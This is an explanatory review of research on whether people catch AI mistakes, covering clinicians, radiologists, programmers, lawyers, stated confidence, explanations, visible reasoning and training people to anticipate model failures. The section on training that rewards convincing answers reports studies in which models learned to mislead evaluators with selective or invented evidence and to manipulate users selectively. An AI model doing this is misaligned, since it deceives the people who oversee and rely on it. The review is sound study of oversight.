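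A traffic light gives physicians no medical information beyond a hint that the advice may be wrong. The improvement therefore suggests that some physicians could have done better without the light if they had been more suspicious of the cases with planted errors. The score covers the quality of their reasoning across all six cases, so it doesn't show how many of those errors they caught.

### How much does expertise help?

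The clearest evidence on experience comes from an older radiology experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

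| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the software's suggestion was wrong, experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time. When the suggestion was right, the three groups' accuracy differed by no more than three points. A hospital that looked only at cases where the software was right would have had almost no way to tell which radiologists could catch its mistakes.

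The mammogram experiment doesn't give an error rate for chatbot users, because the researchers supplied the suggestions instead of using a working product, and each rating was a single category rather than a paragraph of reasoning. But its result resembles one from a study of language models, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*. Lists of possible diagnoses from a model improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists, and the gains shrank markedly when the model's responses were biased, so the physicians who benefit most from a model may also depend most on its accuracy.

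*A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomized trial of Google's medical model AMIE, reports a more encouraging result. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. The researchers say that the cardiologists identified most hallucinations, and that cardiologists and AMIE together made fewer errors overall. In one example, AMIE's response included a heart scan abnormality that the scan report didn't explicitly mention. A cardiologist can check that against the report, which is easier than judging whether a plausible diagnosis is correct.

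The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it can't include hallucinations they overlooked. They also made fewer errors overall with AMIE, which is better evidence for using it. But that doesn't measure detection either, because good advice can prevent more mistakes than undetected bad advice causes.

### Programmers reading AI-written code

Code is unusual in that a reviewer can run it, but programmers also review one another's code by reading it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they read four files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code before AI coding assistants were available, but labels in some of the files attributed certain passages to an AI tool. Any difference in how participants read the code therefore came from the label.

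Participants looked longer at passages with the AI label, up to 60% longer when the code was complex. They didn't read them more thoroughly, judging by how far their eyes jumped between stops (longer jumps suggest skimming). The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not score whether participants found them. Looking longer may help, because an earlier eye-tracking study linked time spent on buggy code to the number of bugs found. But people may also look longer because they have already noticed something wrong.

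Fourteen of the 32 participants used the prompt, which the label showed along with the tool's name. Some treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it. Like the heart-scan report, the prompt gave reviewers something definite to compare the output with. That comparison would not have helped if the prompt had asked for the wrong thing.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) reports a much larger experiment at Microsoft, in which 447 engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. Telling them that the author had used AI did not bias their reviews, but the author's supposed seniority did. Comments were optional at first, and some engineers left none on code with planted bugs, so the researchers required at least one comment for the remaining reviews. An engineer who left no comment may still have noticed the bug, but a colleague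 relying on the review would not have learned about it.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers can check a citation in minutes by looking up the case, and courts punish them for citing cases that don't exist, but invented citations still reach judges. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 lawsuit in New York, two lawyers submitted a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes. The judge fined them $5,000.

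The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions that deal with such material. By November 2025 it held more than 500 cases and was growing by several a day. Many involve people who represented themselves, but many others involve lawyers.

These cases show that even easily detected mistakes get through if nobody checks. They don't show how often lawyers miss invented citations, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. 500 cases would be 5% of 10,000 such filings but 0.005% of ten million. The count also leaves out invented citations that lawyers removed before filing and those that neither the judge nor the other side noticed. A rise in the number of cases could mean that lawyers use chatbots more, that they check less, or that courts have become better at finding fakes.

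### Training that rewards convincing answers

Training can also affect how hard a model's mistakes are to detect. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the training procedure makes answers like the approved ones more likely. People can approve an answer because it is right or because it looks right. Suppose a model is right half the time, and evaluators approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is

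0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%.

If the model's accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, its approval rate rises to 72%. The approval rate would also reach 72% if accuracy stayed at 50% but evaluators approved 64% of the model's wrong answers instead of 40%. Training based only on approvals rewards both changes equally.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the second kind of change can happen without anyone intending it. They trained small models on questions about long texts and on programming problems. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made the models better at convincing evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented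 evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tried.

The models were weak by today's standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors. Later that year, Williams, Carroll and colleagues found a related effect in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Models trained on approval from simulated users learned to manipulate the users who rewarded manipulation, even when they were only 2% of the total, while behaving normally toward the rest. Because the users were simulated, the experiment didn't measure how well real people detect mistakes, but it suggests that spot checks on ordinary users could miss the manipulation.

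Developers now also train models on math and programming problems that software can grade. If the final answer is wrong, the model gets no reward for a persuasive explanation. But many of the answers people most need help checking, such as legal advice or a reply to a patient, have no automatic grader.

### When mistakes become rare

Better models make fewer mistakes, which could make reviewers worse at catching the ones that remain. When people search images for a target in experiments, they miss it more often if it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools among other objects in a simulation of airport baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

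The last three columns of this table work out what those rates would mean for 1,000 images.

| Images with a target | Targets missed | Number missed | Number found | Images searched per target found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 7% | 35 | 465 | 2 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 | 84 | 12 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 | 7 | 143 |

People who rarely find a target give up on each image sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. Wanting stronger evidence is partly reasonable, because the same clue is less reliable when mistakes are rare. For example, an odd phrase might appear in 80% of a chatbot's wrong drafts and 5% of its right ones. If 10% of all drafts are wrong, a draft with the phrase has a 64% chance of being wrong. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 14%, and a reviewer who investigates will usually find nothing. After enough false alarms, many reviewers would stop investigating.

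If review of a chatbot's answers followed the same pattern, a better model would still be safer overall, since far fewer errors would get through. But the reviewer would contribute much less. If the error rate fell from 10% to 1%, the reviewer would catch seven errors per 1,000 answers reviewed instead of 84.

No published experiment seems to have changed only how often a chatbot is wrong and counted the errors reviewers miss. The low-prevalence effect may not apply to chatbot review, because reading a letter differs from scanning an image, and a physician who has to act on a diagnosis may think about it more than a volunteer thinks about a picture of a suitcase. Still, studies of professional reviewers mostly use a much higher error rate than a good chatbot has on routine work. Errors were planted in half of the cases in the Pakistani trials, 30% of the later mammogram suggestions and 22%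 of the drafts to patients. If the effect does apply, professionals would miss an even larger share of equally subtle errors in daily use than they did in these studies.

A realistic test would need many reviews. At an error rate of 1%, the 1,788 reviews in the Microsoft experiment would have contained about 18 errors, and most of the 447 engineers would not have seen one.

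## Do stated confidence, explanations and visible reasoning help?

When mistakes are rare, a reviewer needs some sign of which answers to check closely. One possible source is the chatbot itself, which can sound sure or unsure, explain its answer, cite sources or show the reasoning it wrote before answering. Each of these can help only if it differs between right and wrong answers, and if people notice the difference and act on it.

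### Confidence that readers don't see

A language model calculates how probable each possible answer is, but users normally see only the text it writes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared those probabilities with how confident people were in the answers after reading the text. For multiple-choice questions from MMLU, they recorded the probability that GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, an older Google model, gave to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they had a small version of GPT-4o answer and then judge its own answer true or false, and they recorded the probability it gave to "true". In this detection task, participants read the question, the answer and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

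To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the estimates into bands and compared the average estimate in each band with the share of answers that were right. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of estimates in each band:

Σ (estimates in band ÷ all estimates) × |average estimate − share right|

An error of 0.26 means people's estimates were off by 26 percentage points on average. The table also includes a second experiment, in which the wording of the explanation matched the model's confidence.

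| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o (small) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration error: model's probabilities | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC: model's probabilities | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
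| AUC: readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the model's calibration and its readers' the calibration gap, and the difference in AUC the discrimination gap. The discrimination gap matters more to a reviewer with limited time. Suppose ten of the housing charity's 100 drafts are wrong, and a caseworker checks the 20 with the lowest confidence estimates. If the estimates for correct and wrong drafts follow bell curves, the caseworker would find about three of the wrong drafts with an AUC of 0.59, four with 0.69 and five with 0.75. Checking 20 drafts at random would find about two. With ordinary explanations, then, readers did only a little better than chance. The model's own probabilities, which they never saw, would have been a moderately useful guide.

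The calibration gap is harder to interpret because the researchers chose questions that spread each model's confidence evenly from low to high, which made the models less accurate than usual. The small GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample. Someone who judged the model's usual accuracy correctly would therefore look badly overconfident in this experiment.

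Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not detectably better at judging GPT-3.5's answers about it (AUC 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest). But these were members of the public rating their own knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about specialists.

### Putting doubt into words

In the second experiment, the explanations began with some version of "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came in three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones had a median of 34. The shortest responses gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words.

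People's confidence closely followed the wording. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements). Readers who find a detailed answer more convincing than a short one are probably responding to the detail rather than to the answer's accuracy.

The models' wording in this experiment was unrelated to their confidence, because participants saw each version about equally often. To estimate what would happen if the two matched, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where they did, for example where GPT-3.5 gave its answer a low probability and the participant saw "I am not sure". Both calibration and discrimination improved, as the table shows.

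That improvement is somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the cutoffs between low, medium and high probabilities that worked best on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 instead of 0.694, still better than the 0.589 for ordinary explanations.

Better judgments about the model did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't make participants' own answers more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to correct the model. When they overruled it, their answers were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. An organization would need to pair warnings about low confidence with a way for doubtful readers to check the answer, such as looking up the rule or asking a colleague.

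Telling a model to sound unsure can also introduce mistakes. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. But it ended one of its "not sure" explanations by naming a different option, linear momentum, as the correct answer.

Small differences in phrasing can have a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The figure was 68% for "I would answer it's", which gives no clear indication of confidence. People who respond this strongly will reject many good answers if a model says it isn't sure about things it usually gets right.

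An experiment with 404 American adults suggests that doubtful wording can help even when it carries no information. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. An AI search assistant answered four of the questions correctly and four incorrectly. In one group, half of the assistant's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". These participants got about 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% for people who saw the answers without hedging and 74% for people who had no AI assistant.

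The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges seem to have worked by making people more careful. Participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

Being more careful helps people when half of a chatbot's answers are wrong, but it may not when the chatbot is more accurate. In a rough, exploratory breakdown, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 92% to 89% when the AI was right and raised it from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, hedges raised accuracy on hedged answers by an average of 2.7 percentage points. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, hedges placed at random would lower that accuracy by 1.9 points. To help users, an AI that accurate would have to hedge more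 often on its wrong answers than on its right ones.

### Explanations and sources

An explanation might expose a wrong answer, because a false conclusion needs a false fact or a bad argument to support it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people and a fictional AI called Theta. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta got about half of them right. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

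The last two columns of the table show how accurate participants would be overall if they accepted answers at these rates from an AI that was right 50% or 90% of the time.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy, AI right 50% | Overall accuracy, AI right 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
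| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. They also made people less interested in checking further. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, adding an explanation reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

Without sources, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This is partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. The result therefore doesn't show that people generally prefer a chatbot's errors.

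Sources were the only addition that made people both more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Whether an organization should show sources alone depends on whether it wants reviewers to be more accurate overall or to catch more mistakes. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people shown both sources and explanations would be more accurate overall, because they would reject fewer right answers. But they would catch only 23% of the mistakes, compared with 32% for people shown sources alone.

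Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked ended up with the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they were trying. Most of those who clicked still gave the wrong answer in these cases, although the sources were real and mostly accurate. Chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support their claims, which could make a wrong answer more convincing to the many people who never open them.

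Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Theta's explanation about Brazil included the claim that more than two thirds of the continent's people live there, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Contradictions therefore helped participants reject wrong answers, but most people missed or disregarded them, even though the responses were under 180 words and required no special knowledge. With only three examples, the difference could also be due to those particular questions.

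### Can an explanation help people predict other answers?

An explanation that doesn't reveal whether the current answer is right could still help a reader predict the model's answers to other questions, if it describes a rule the model follows. Researchers use the term "counterfactual simulatability" for whether an explanation lets someone predict the model's answer to a changed version of the question.

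Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, introduced a way to measure it. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader would infer that it will also say penguins can fly. If it does, the explanation was a good guide to the model, though a poor guide to penguins. The researchers wrote up their measure, which they call precision, as

changed questions where the reader's inference matches the model's answer ÷ changed questions where the explanation implies an answer.

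In one example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't. On yes-or-no questions, the answers people expected from the explanations matched those GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The match was no better for explanations that people found more factually correct and logical. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make its behavior easier to predict.

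Those figures are for models from 2023, and they don't show that the explanations helped. Chen and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the model's answer without an explanation, and people can often guess a model's next answer from its first answer alone. They also counted only questions whose answers the explanation implied, which excluded more than 40% of the yes-or-no questions they generated.

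In a 2026 experiment, Hong and Roth asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first from its original answer alone and then with its explanation as well. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be luck. Average confidence rose considerably, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may have come from practice, since the round with explanations came second.

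The kind of follow-up mattered far more than the explanation. Without an explanation, participants correctly predicted 82% of GPT-4's answers when the follow-up only changed a word, such as "all" to "some". When it changed an assumption behind the original question, for instance by supposing that France had a president instead of a king, they predicted 36% correctly without an explanation and 40% with one, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Some participants commented that the explanation didn't cover the changed condition.

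Explanations sometimes made predictions worse. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and took it to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as a convincing detail that was unrelated to the model's next answer.

The paper's claim that explanations consistently improve predictions is based mainly on tests in which language models stood in for people. With explanations, the weaker of two such models improved by about 30 percentage points and the stronger by about 15. The models could decline to guess, so some of the improvement may have come from declining less often. They were also poor substitutes for people. On questions that people also answered, the models' predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, while two coin flips would match 50% of the time.

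Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but this was on the narrower task of judging what an explanation implies. A model may be good at working out those implications and still respond to an explanation very differently from a person who has to make a prediction.

People can also predict a model's wrong answer without anticipating a mistake. A reader who correctly predicts the answer "penguins can fly" has anticipated an error only if they know that penguins can't fly.

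### Reading a model's reasoning

Some chatbots show users the reasoning the model writes before it answers. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its conclusion. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentences in the reasoning affected a later one.

The researchers used two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on simple school math problems. To find out whether one sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. They had the models always choose the most probable token so that random variation wouldn't cause the change.

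Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a stretch of reasoning and asked them to pick the only one of four earlier sentences that had affected a later sentence. Participants also saw how the model's new sentence began after the deletion, and could earn a bonus for a high score. They averaged 29.0% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. Background in science or math, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no detectable difference. Taking the most popular answer to each question raised accuracy only to 40%.

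In one problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters", and participants had to find the sentence it depended on. The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", although an earlier sentence that gave the length of each sprint would be a sensible choice. Deleting that earlier sentence changed nothing, presumably because the model could still read the length in the problem.

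The example shows how much the result depends on how the test defines a cause. A person who picks the sentence with the length has correctly identified information the model needed, even though the model could do without that sentence. If two sentences contain the same fact, deleting either one may have no effect, and the test would then count neither as a cause. The 29.0% is also an average of two quite different scores, 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen-3's.

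The study doesn't measure how well people find mistakes in a model's reasoning, because both models solved every problem. A reader who sees "60 × 9 = 450" can tell the arithmetic is wrong without knowing which sentence led the model to write it. Visible reasoning may well help people detect such mistakes, because it gives them something specific to check.

The result is more of a problem for anticipating a chatbot's answers. Suppose the charity's chatbot concludes that a tenant can challenge an eviction, and its reasoning mentions that the landlord gave too little notice. A caseworker might infer that the chatbot would reach a different conclusion if the notice had been long enough. The caseworker would be assuming that the sentence about notice affected the conclusion, and Levy and colleagues' participants could barely identify such connections. Changing the notice period and asking again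 would be a better test than reading the reasoning more carefully.

People may also have less reasoning to read in future. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Showing users what happens inside the model

If a model's text is an unreliable guide to its behavior, its internal activity might be a better one. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes a display that turns this activity into a chart of personality traits, meant to help people who write instructions for a custom chatbot anticipate its behavior before they use it.

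As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. To find the pattern for a trait such as empathy, the researchers had a small Llama model respond to the same situations under instructions to be empathetic and under instructions to be cold. They averaged the activations for each and subtracted one average from the other. The result, *b*, is a direction in the space of possible activations. If *a* is the list of activations at the end of a user's instructions, the trait's score is

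(*a* · *b*) ÷ |*b*|,

which measures how far *a* points in the direction of *b*. The display shows the scores as wedges around a circle, with longer wedges for stronger traits.

Eighty people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would offer emotional support, and predicted how strongly it would show each trait. About half of them then saw the display before chatting with the chatbot, and the rest did not. Participants' predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyze. They expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree), than its scores indicated.

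People were better at this than the count of 11 suggests. Their predictions correlated positively with the scores on all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. They could tell to some extent which instructions would produce a more empathetic chatbot, even though they misjudged the level. The levels are hard to compare because the researchers had to convert participants' 0-to-10 ratings and the model's activations to a common scale. The scores are themselves predictions from the instructions, not measurements of how the chatbot behaved in conversation.

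Participants predicted the traits only before they could see the display, so the experiment didn't directly test whether it improved their predictions. Afterwards, those who had seen the display rated their own ability to predict unintended behavior no higher than those who hadn't. They also didn't revise their instructions more often or end up with noticeably different chatbots.

People who saw the display rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. At the end of the session, they also trusted their chatbot slightly more than the other group did (5.60 compared with 5.13). It isn't clear that the display caused this, since trust did not rise significantly more in one group than in the other during the session. If it did, it increased trust without making people feel better able to predict what the chatbot would do.

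Hallucination is the trait on the chart most relevant to someone worried about wrong answers, and the scores captured it least well. Karny and colleagues checked the scores against instructions written to produce each trait at five strengths. The intended strength explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for empathy, sociality, formality, humor and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination.

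## Can people learn to predict a chatbot's mistakes?

If a chatbot's own text is a poor guide to its errors, people could learn in advance which kinds of question it gets wrong. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, compare this to a class workers might take before operating a machine. People might also learn this through ordinary use, provided they find out when the chatbot was wrong.

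### Teaching people where a model fails

Mozannar and colleagues first record how people perform a task alone and when they choose to rely on an AI. Software converts each example into a list of numbers, giving similar examples similar numbers. It then searches for clusters of examples where people relied on the AI when they should have ignored it, or the reverse. A language model describes each cluster in words.

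A useful description fits the examples in the cluster and excludes examples outside it. For photos of empty highways at night, the language model's first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather, but not the absence of cars. The software looked for photos outside the cluster that fit this description and found a busy city street at night. After two rounds of such counterexamples, the description specified an uncongested highway.

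In each lesson, participants answer one example and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then read a description of the cluster the example came from, see how accurate people and the AI are on that cluster, and can browse more examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

The researchers tried this on two tasks, with about 50 people in each group. In one, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred road photos with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU with help from GPT-3.5.

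| | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on MMLU questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

The lessons raised accuracy by about five points on the photos but made no difference on the questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-3.5 was much better at the questions than the participants were, and because its one-sentence explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people could already tell when to doubt it. The comparison group had also learned something about the AI, because everyone received a card showing its accuracy overall and on some types of example.

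### Which patterns are worth teaching?

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined each step of the method to find out why it hadn't worked with GPT-3.5. One possibility was that the model had no failure patterns to teach, meaning no describable types of question that it got wrong unusually often. If its errors were scattered over hundreds of rare types, nobody could remember them all.

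They use two measures to decide whether a pattern is worth teaching:

coverage = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit the pattern

Suppose the housing charity's chatbot has answered 1,000 questions and got 100 wrong.

| Pattern | Wrong answers | Right answers | Coverage | Error ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
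| Anything about eviction | 70 | 430 | 70% | 0.16 |
| Notice periods | 30 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Notice periods for houseboats | 3 | 1 | 3% | 3.00 |

A caseworker who stopped using the chatbot for anything about eviction would avoid most of its errors but lose 430 good answers. The houseboat rule would affect almost no answers, good or bad. The rule about notice periods is the most useful of the three, since it would avoid 30 errors and lose 30 good answers.

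A model with an error ratio of *r* on a group of questions gets *r*/(1 + *r*) of them wrong. Stringham and colleagues set their threshold at 0.5, or one wrong answer in three, but say that the right threshold depends on the stakes. They sorted GPT-3.5's answers by MMLU's existing subject labels. All five math subjects passed the threshold, as did two health subjects, which accounted for 36.7% of the health errors. GPT-3.5's errors therefore did follow patterns that people could be taught, although for math the only lesson is that they should not use it.

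### Can software find the patterns?

Most collections of real questions have no such labels, so software has to find the patterns. Stringham and colleagues tested four methods on patterns they already knew from the labels. A language model rated how well each method's descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). They consider a description rated 4 detailed enough to teach from, while one rated 3 often leaves out something important.

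The simplest method is to give a language model all the wrong answers and have it describe what they have in common. This mostly scored between 3 and 4.5, while Mozannar and colleagues' method never scored above 3.25. For errors in abstract algebra, the simple method's description mentioned field extensions and cyclic groups. Mozannar and colleagues' method described the errors in terms of complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning, which would leave a reader unsure which math questions to avoid. Participants in the original experiment may therefore have studied poor descriptions.

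Even these scores may overstate how well the methods work. The researchers gave some methods the number of patterns to look for, which nobody would know with a new model. The scores also measure only whether a method found the known patterns, with no penalty for reporting false ones.

### Measuring anticipation instead of accuracy

Lessons can also teach people where a model makes mistakes without making their answers more accurate. Suppose a pattern covers 20 of 100 questions, and GPT-3.5 gets ten of those 20 right. A participant who learns the pattern perfectly will ignore the model on all 20 and answer alone. At people's 53% accuracy on MMLU, they would get about 11 right, hardly more than if they had followed the model. A caseworker who could look up the answers might get 18 right, so the same lesson would add eight correct answers.

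Stringham and colleagues therefore tested anticipation directly by showing participants a question and asking whether they would use the AI for it, would not use it or were uncertain. The researchers reused Mozannar and colleagues' questions and descriptions and added questions that fit none of the descriptions. Twenty participants responded to 20 questions before and after the lessons, and 18 improved. The average gain was 0.88 standard deviations (a measure of how much results vary between people), and researchers conventionally call an effect above 0.8 large. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points among participants without a graduate-level background in computer science and by 11 among the rest.

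The results varied widely by subject. The table shows participants' accuracy at anticipating GPT-3.5's failures.

| Subject | Before lessons | After lessons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| High-school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| High-school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
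| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Nearly all the subjects on which predictions improved were named in the descriptions. None of the subjects on which predictions got worse were named, and participants seem to have applied the wrong description to them. One lesson was that GPT-3.5 usually succeeds on questions related to sociology. Participants probably counted moral scenarios as sociology, since they predicted failure on these questions 16 times before the lessons and only three times afterwards, although they had been right to expect failures. They wrongly expected failure on statistics and machine learning, probably because of a description of math questions.

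The study is weak evidence that teaching works in general. It had no control group that responded twice without lessons in between, so some of the improvement could come from practice. Participants saw the same questions both times, on the same day, and nobody tested what they remembered later. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends after a pilot with paid online workers went badly. Even after rewriting the pilot's instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six workers to have understood the task.

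The scoring may also exaggerate how much participants learned. On the five questions that fit none of the descriptions, they scored 0 before the lessons and 0.63 afterwards. To answer these correctly, participants had to recognize that no description applied, which they could not have done before reading the descriptions. If the overall score includes these questions, they alone would add about 16 points, most of the average gain.

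### Better models may leave less to teach

Stringham and colleagues also looked for patterns in MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school math problems sorted by the skill each one requires. At the same threshold of 0.5, GPT-3.5 had five teachable patterns, which covered 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. Opus, the most capable Claude 3 model, also had fewer patterns (four) than Sonnet and Haiku (seven each). These counts exclude one type of problem with 0% accuracy, which the researchers treated as an outlier, though it would have been the easiest pattern to teach.

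They point out that one pattern is easier to remember than five. But someone who had learned GPT-4o's one pattern perfectly would still have no warning of 89% of its errors, compared with 62% of GPT-3.5's errors for someone who had learned all five of its patterns.

Part of this decline comes from the threshold itself, because a model that is rarely wrong will fail a third of the time on few types of question. Stringham and colleagues note that accurate models may need a lower threshold. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 of 10,000 answers wrong, and 40 of the errors are among 400 answers about notice periods. The error ratio for these answers is only 0.11, and it would be foolish to stop using the chatbot for such questions when it gets 90% of them right. But a reviewer who checked only those answers would see 40% of the errors while reading 4% of the output.

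With better models, people may therefore have few rules about when not to use them, but still have useful rules about what to check. These rules are harder to discover because there are fewer errors to learn from. A sample of 1,000 graded answers from this chatbot would contain about ten errors, with only four about notice periods, which could easily be a coincidence.

### Does ordinary use teach the same lesson?

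In Mozannar and colleagues' lessons, participants found out after every practice example whether the AI had been right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can learn without that information. Undergraduates answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer each time. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others.

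In the fifth, it argued against whichever correct answer the participant had been most sure of. The table shows how many participants it talked into the wrong answer.

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not | 38% | 48% |

Participants who learned the correct answers relied much less on the assistant that had misled them. Without this feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference to how much they relied on it (the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance). In a separate experiment without feedback, participants were unsure about the fifth question, and roughly 90% adopted the assistant's answer whatever its record.

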